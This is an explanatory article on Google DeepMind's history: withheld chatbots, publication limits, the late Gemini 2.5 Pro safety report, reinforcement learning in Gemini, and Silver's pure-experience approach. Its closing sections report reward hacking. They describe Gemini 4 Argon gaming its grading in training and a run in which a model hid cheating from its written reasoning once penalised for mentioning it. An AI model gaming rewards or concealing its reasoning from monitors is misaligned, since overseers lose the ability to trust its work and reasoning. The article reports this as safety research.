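Thibault Sottiaux, who spent six years at DeepMind and now leads engineering on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, offered a commercial explanation in August 2026. According to IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026) ("Did Google build an AI chatbot a year before ChatGPT?"), he said that DeepMind had built a similar product, LMChat, a year before ChatGPT came out, and that the company shelved it for fear of competing with Google Search. He added that Google did not allow DeepMind to release anything that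 might disrupt Google's existing business.

Sottiaux works for a competitor, and he was recalling events from almost five years earlier. It is also unclear how LMChat relates to Sparrow, though he said LMChat's code name later changed. His claim still matters because, if Google had such a rule, fixing every flaw in Sparrow would not have freed DeepMind to launch a rival to search.

Jeff Dean has described a similar decision at Google itself. He said the company built a chatbot before OpenAI did but held it back because it had some safety issues and did not always get things right by the standards of a search engine, as Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) reports. This explanation combines caution with concern for Google's reputation. People expect true answers from a search engine, so a chatbot that invents facts could damage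 Google more than a start-up. But Dean was talking about Google's chatbot, so his account does not establish why DeepMind kept Sparrow private.

The timing suggests that DeepMind's caution was real but depended on what its rivals did. In September 2022 Sparrow was not close to commercial use, but by January 2023 Hassabis was discussing a beta. DeepMind had announced no major improvement to Sparrow in those months, but ChatGPT had attracted an enormous audience, and DeepMind had more to lose by waiting. Hassabis still wanted a limited trial and better citations, which was more careful than releasing Sparrow to everyone.

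Nobody outside the company could have enforced that caution. DeepMind's internal ethics committee, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, passed its disagreements up to the lab's executives. When TIME asked Ibrahim what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet, she said, "We haven't had that issue yet."

### What Hassabis says he would have preferred

Hassabis returned to the subject in April 2026, on Cleo Abram's interview programme Huge Conversations. A year earlier, he had told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold". Abram reminded him of this and described how ChatGPT's release had pulled him from science into running Google's consumer AI. He agreed and said this was how it had felt from the inside.

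In his ideal world, he said, the best scientists would have built artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) in a joint effort like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, even if this took a decade or two longer. In the meantime, the public could have benefited from new medicines, materials and sources of energy produced by specialised systems like AlphaFold.

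He also told Abram that DeepMind had been working on chatbots before ChatGPT: "We were playing around with that, as were the other leading labs." He credited OpenAI with scaling the technology up and releasing it, and said nobody had expected it to become so popular. In his view, people who build a system are so aware of its flaws that they fail to see how useful others will find it, even when it makes things up.

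Thinking a chatbot is too flawed to be useful is a different reason to withhold it from thinking it is dangerous. A lab with the first reason will change its mind once millions of people want a chatbot, while a lab with the second will still keep it private. DeepMind behaved more like the first in early 2023. Hassabis may have believed both, since the same errors made Sparrow look risky and unappealing. But if he underestimated demand, that explains some of what now looks like restraint.

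He also gave Abram some good arguments against his own ideal. Competition has sped up progress, and the public can now use systems that are perhaps three to six months behind the ones in the labs. He thinks it is probably better for society to meet AI gradually than all at once. No lab can fully understand a system through its own tests, however good they are, because millions of users will find problems its staff never thought of.

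The last point counts against keeping Sparrow private. A few hundred participants could show DeepMind how often Sparrow broke its 23 rules, but they were unlikely to discover all the missing rules. A small beta would have been a reasonable way to look for them. The argument for release is weaker for more powerful systems, because a lab can correct a rude answer after release but may be unable to undo the harm if a model helps someone build a weapon.

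### Openness about research after the merger

Even before the merger, DeepMind weighed the risks of publishing its research. Hassabis told TIME that the lab's ethics board had discussed whether to publish the Chinchilla paper, since less scrupulous companies might exploit its scaling rule. DeepMind published it partly because, in his words, "we weren't the only people to know".

In that interview, three months before the merger, he warned that this openness might have to end. He complained of "freeloaders" who read other labs' research but contributed none, and said they included nation states.

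By April 2025 DeepMind's publication rules were much tighter, according to a Financial Times investigation based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the findings as stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the lab now publishing Google Brain's transformer work.

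According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, a technology blog, DeepMind replied that the process saved researchers wasted effort by letting them know early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The number of papers doesn't answer the complaint, because a lab can publish hundreds and still withhold the few that would help a competitor most.

A six-month delay is also less drastic than it sounds, since Gopher's paper took longer than that to appear without any such rule. If DeepMind had held the Chinchilla paper for an extra six months, it would have come out in September 2022, still before ChatGPT. But the field now moves faster, and a result can be of little use to other labs after six months.

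The kinds of research that the company held back make its motive easier to judge. Hassabis's worry about freeloaders and hostile states would justify withholding methods that make models more powerful, but not unflattering comparisons. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the Financial Times's sources, the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The company could have had an innocent reason to delay the OpenAI work if a weakness was a security flaw that OpenAI needed time to fix, but the unflattering results about Google's models are hard to explain except as protection of the product.

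### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had also made promises about what it would publish when it released a model. In July 2023, three months after the merger, it signed commitments at the White House. Fortune (2025) reports that these included a pledge to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing.

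Gemini 2.5 Pro put these promises to the test in 2025. TIME gives the following dates:

- 25 March: Google releases the model without a model card, which would usually cover its safety tests. Within days it offers the model to all of its free users.
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, tells TechCrunch that the release is "experimental". She says that Google has already run safety tests and will publish a card when the model leaves that stage.
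- 16 April: Google publishes a card with a brief section on safety.
- 28 April: Google adds 17 pages on specific tests, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.
- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI publishes an open letter of complaint from 60 UK parliamentarians.

In the letter, the lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said all its models go through "rigorous safety checks", including some by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing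 body, and other outside groups.

The lawmakers asked for a fixed timetable, which suggests that the Seoul pledge did not contain one, so Google could argue that a late report still met the pledge. But calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" is a poor excuse for a late report when hundreds of millions of people can use the model. Google said it made such releases to try a model out in a limited way and improve it with users' feedback. That describes the private beta Hassabis once proposed for Sparrow much better than it describes Gemini 2.5 Pro.

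Google's position on outside testing was weaker. The April update mentioned external testers without naming them. The company later told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the model to the AI Security Institute only after the release, too late for the institute's findings to delay the launch. Nobody has produced evidence that Google skipped its own tests, but for more than a month outsiders had only the company's word that it had done them.

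DeepMind published Sparrow's failure rates but kept the chatbot private. The merged lab released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its test results. Some change was inevitable because Sparrow was a research project and Gemini was Google's main AI product, but finishing a safety report first need not delay a launch for long.

Google's rivals were no quicker to publish safety information. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card, and xAI had still published nothing on Grok 4 when the letter came out. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, said that his group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. In January 2023 Hassabis had urged competitors to be more careful, but by 2025 Google DeepMind was about as forthcoming as they were.

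Miller concludes that voluntary pledges do not work and that governments should regulate. Hassabis, who also wants urgent action on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a self-regulatory organisation for the industry. Connor Leahy, a prominent critic of the AI companies, objects that this would give the industry regulatory power, and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence instead. Any such body would also have to decide how to handle models that a company never releases but uses to develop stronger ones, because a model can be harmful even if it stays in the lab.

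## Whether Gemini abandoned reinforcement learning or absorbed it

In June 2023, two months after the merger, Hassabis told Wired that Gemini would be "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4*, the plan was to use AlphaGo's techniques, including reinforcement learning and tree search, to make Gemini better at solving problems and planning. Google DeepMind still presents its history as one continuous programme. In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton presented a game-playing agent built on Gemini as a continuation of the work on the Atari agent, AlphaGo and AlphaStar.

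David Silver, who led the lab's reinforcement learning team, has left to build a system much closer to AlphaZero. He and his former teacher Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, think that starting from human text is the wrong path to superhuman intelligence, however much reinforcement learning follows.

The results Hassabis promised took a while to appear. Early Gemini models began answering as soon as they had read the question, with no stage for planning or testing ideas. Google released its first Gemini model with such a stage, 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, eighteen months after the Wired interview.

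### How reinforcement learning trains Gemini to reason

Jack Rae, the first author of the Gopher paper, later led the work on "thinking" in Gemini. Rae explained in *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (2025) that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation if it has to answer immediately. Thinking lets the model write intermediate text first. Each token requires another pass through the network, and the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports up to tens of thousands of passes before an answer.

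The extra passes help only if the model uses them well, and this is what reinforcement learning teaches. The basic procedure is simple:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass certain tests.
2. Have it write several solutions, each with its own reasoning.
3. Check the results, and give each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0.
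4. Adjust the model so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failures less likely.
5. Repeat with new problems.

Google has not published the exact rule it uses for the fourth step. A common version is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ attempts, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of all the attempts. This is close to the rule that trained AlphaGo by self-play, with a written solution in place of a game. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

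If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in a batch of eight. A network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 20-token solution about once in $10^{100}$ attempts. In Go, even two players who move at random will produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game, while Gemini needs to be fairly competent before this kind of training can start.

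Rae said his team wasn't sure that a signal as vague as right or wrong would be enough. But in an early run, a model working on a number puzzle proposed a formula, tested it, and tried another approach when it failed. The reward had depended only on the final answer, and nobody had prescribed those steps.

### How close this is to AlphaGo

Gemini's rewards come from several sources. AlphaGo's only reward was the result of the game, and Sparrow relied on models of human judgement. *Gemini 2.5* describes a focus on "verifiable rewards" and on rewards from models that grade answers. It also says that Google gave reinforcement learning more compute than before and trained Gemini on tasks that require several actions and the use of tools. Gemini's reward in mathematics and coding is therefore fairly close to AlphaGo's, though in other areas it still depends on something like a judgement.

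The resemblance is weaker in search. AlphaGo searched a tree of possible moves. Gemini usually writes one long chain of reasoning, in which it may abandon an idea and go back, but no separate program keeps track of the alternatives. A mode called Deep Think comes closer because it follows several chains in parallel and combines their results. By Rae's figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the median participant at the 2025 USA Math Olympiad, and Deep Think raised it to roughly the 65th percentile. Rae didn't say how much computation either result took, so the gain may have required much more of it.

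Like AlphaGo, which began by imitating people, Gemini starts from human data, though from far more of it. A training-data summary that Google (2026) prepared in July lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict. For the later stages it lists examples of how to follow instructions, human preferences and data for reinforcement learning. In its use of human data, Gemini fits the combination with "AlphaGo-type systems" that Hassabis promised, but it differs from AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

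### The Mathematical Olympiads and SIMA 2

The two traditions came together most visibly in mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point below gold.

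AlphaProof closely resembled AlphaZero. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and searched through possible steps much as AlphaZero searched through moves. It learned from the proofs that Lean verified. But it began with a network that had been pretrained on code and mathematics and also trained on proofs written by people. Experts had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

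A year later, an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, mentions both new reinforcement learning techniques that use theorem-proving data and a curated collection of good solutions. The version that Google released to subscribers that August was faster but reached only bronze level on the same problems.

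The two olympiads had different problems, so the seven extra points are an imprecise measure of progress, and the change of method is more informative. Within a year, a general language model trained with reinforcement learning had outperformed the lab's specialised descendant of AlphaZero. Google then used similar training in its main product. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists reinforcement learning with multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. AI systems have since moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics.

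With SIMA 2, DeepMind returned to video games, where it had first tested its agents. SIMA 2 is a Gemini-based agent that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the developers started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model in the family, and trained it to imitate people playing. They added examples in which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue to accompany the actions. Then they used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results could be checked. People placed at random points in the games suggested many of these tasks.

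The finished agent, SIMA 2, succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, which didn't contain Gemini, and came close to human players. The human comparison needs some care, because people played under the same time limits as the agent and some tasks lasted only three seconds. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat and gathering resources. Its success can't all be due to Gemini, since the training methods also changed. But the agent could follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin although its gameplay training was entirely in English, and that ability can only have come from pretraining.

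In another experiment, one Gemini model gave SIMA 2 tasks in an unfamiliar game and another scored SIMA 2's attempts. The agent improved without seeing any human play that game. The team calls this learning "from scratch". That is true of the new skills, but the agent was already built on a language model and had been trained on many hours of human gameplay.

| System | Where learning starts | Source of reward | Search |
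|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games | Result of the game | Tree of moves |
| AlphaZero | Random play | Result of the game | Tree of moves |
| AlphaProof | Code, mathematics and human proofs | Proof checker | Tree of proof steps |
| Gemini 2.5 | Human text, images, audio and video | Checkable answers, grading models and human preferences | Chains of reasoning, in parallel in Deep Think |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini and human gameplay | Checks on completed tasks | Reasoning before acting |

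### Silver's and Sutton's objection

AlphaZero is the only system in the table that started without human data, and it is the one Silver wants to build on. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed that intelligence can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". A squirrel that needs food, for example, has to see, remember, plan and deal with other squirrels. On this view, a good enough learner will acquire those abilities in pursuit of the reward, without anyone designing them separately, and would acquire language the same way.

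The paper offers a hypothesis about what could work, with no estimate of how long it would take. An agent might need an impossible number of trials to discover language by itself. Silver and Sutton were more specific in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), where they predicted that agents would reach superhuman abilities by "learning predominantly from experience". They argued that high-quality human data was running out and could not contain discoveries that humans had yet to make. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and imitating more of that thought would not have led it to Newton's laws.

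Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, connects the argument with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which human experts took for a mistake. If people had been rating AlphaGo's moves one by one, they would probably have marked this strong move down and trained AlphaGo not to play it. This is a good objection to training on human preferences, but a much weaker one to rewarding correct answers, because a program that checks proofs will accept a valid proof however odd it looks. Silver and Sutton treated AlphaProof as an early sign of the era they were predicting, even though its training began with human proofs.

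Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that large language models were about "mimicking people" and did not work out for themselves what to do. He argued that a real goal has to concern the outside world, and that predicting the next token doesn't qualify because the prediction has no effect on what comes next. He also objected that these models don't keep learning from experience once they are in use.

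That last point is true of an ordinary Gemini model, whose parameters stay the same while people use it. But it was also true of AlphaZero, which had stopped learning by the time it played its match against Stockfish. A system that never stops learning would be new for both traditions, and Google DeepMind says it wants one too. Moufarek and Bolton list continual learning among the reasons for the lab's research on EVE Online, a space game whose players have been building and fighting over the same world since 2003. The research begins on a copy of the game without live players.

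Silver has left to pursue his own version. A Google DeepMind spokesperson confirmed his departure to Kahn in January 2026, after he had spent some months on sabbatical. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They are investors in the company and have a strong incentive to make it sound bold. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund also invested, in April.

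Silver's departure is some evidence that the lab had no plans to make pure reinforcement learning its main focus, but not that reinforcement learning had disappeared there, since he had worked on AlphaProof and co-written the first Gemini paper.

### The case for starting with text

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton in October 2025 that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already built much of what it needs into its brain. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain models on internet data instead, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution". Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, also disagreed with him. He thought AlphaZero had shown that enough self-play makes human games unnecessary, but not that using them is harmful.

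Google DeepMind's own record mostly supports starting from human data rather than learning by trial and error alone. AlphaStar was far weaker when it trained without human games. *SIMA 2* says that earlier agents that learned entirely by trial and error mostly failed outside the settings where they had trained. AlphaGo Zero is the main exception, since it did better without human games. But Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner in every game, and self-play always provides an opponent of equal strength. Most tasks people want AI to do have none of these features.

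So far, learning from text looks like a very useful start, and perhaps a necessary one outside games, but it need not limit a model to human ability. AlphaGo began by predicting human moves and became better than any human player because its later training rewarded winning. Whether Gemini can surpass people in subjects other than mathematics and code depends largely on whether anyone can find rewards for those subjects that are as reliable as winning a game.

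### Rewards that a model can game

The return of reinforcement learning also brings back one of its oldest problems, that a program can earn a reward without doing what its designers wanted. Suppose a model has to write code that sorts any list, and gets its reward if the code passes ten tests. It could write a proper sorting program, or one that recognises the ten test lists and prints the expected answers. Either program would earn the reward. AlphaGo had little opportunity to do this, because it was rewarded for winning at Go, which was what its designers wanted.

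*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, and that it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. The first result matters more here because it concerns training itself, and a model that gets away with cheating in training will learn to cheat more.

Developers can read the model's reasoning, which AlphaGo's developers could not do. A model that is about to cheat on a test often writes that it will. Penalising it for writing this is a bad idea, as Google found by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts in one training run also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions themselves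 rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model did not disclose rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4% over the run.

If the signs of cheating are a fair guide to how much the model cheated, the number of cheats it did not mention roughly quadrupled. The model had learned to leave the evidence out of its reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. This was a small run and not part of any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

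Cheng points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this than any other current model. This ability doesn't mean that a model is hiding anything, but it makes the model's written reasoning weaker evidence that it isn't.

Silver's approach might make this even harder. Gemini reasons in readable language because it learned from human text, and an agent that had never seen human text would have no reason to think in English. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in their 2025 essay that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret. They hope that an agent that keeps learning will also notice when people are unhappy with it and adjust. That might happen if the agent's reward depends on people being happy and the agent can't find an easier way to get the reward.

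### What would settle it

The clearest test would be whether an agent trained mainly on its own experience could match models that start from human text, using a similar amount of compute. The test would have to involve work such as medical research or running a business, where nobody can supply a perfect simulator. Ineffable Intelligence may eventually produce an agent that passes. If it does, Silver will have been right that human text was a detour. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the company might have run out of money or time.

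Google could run a more modest experiment now by pretraining several models on different amounts of human text, giving them all the same reinforcement learning, and seeing whether the gap between them closes as training continues. In Go, the gap closed and then reversed. If it closed in other subjects as well, pretraining would look like a temporary support that a strong enough learner can do without. If it stayed open however long they trained, the result would favor Karpathy's view. It would also help to know what share of Gemini's training compute now goes to reinforcement learning. Google has said only that the amount has grown.
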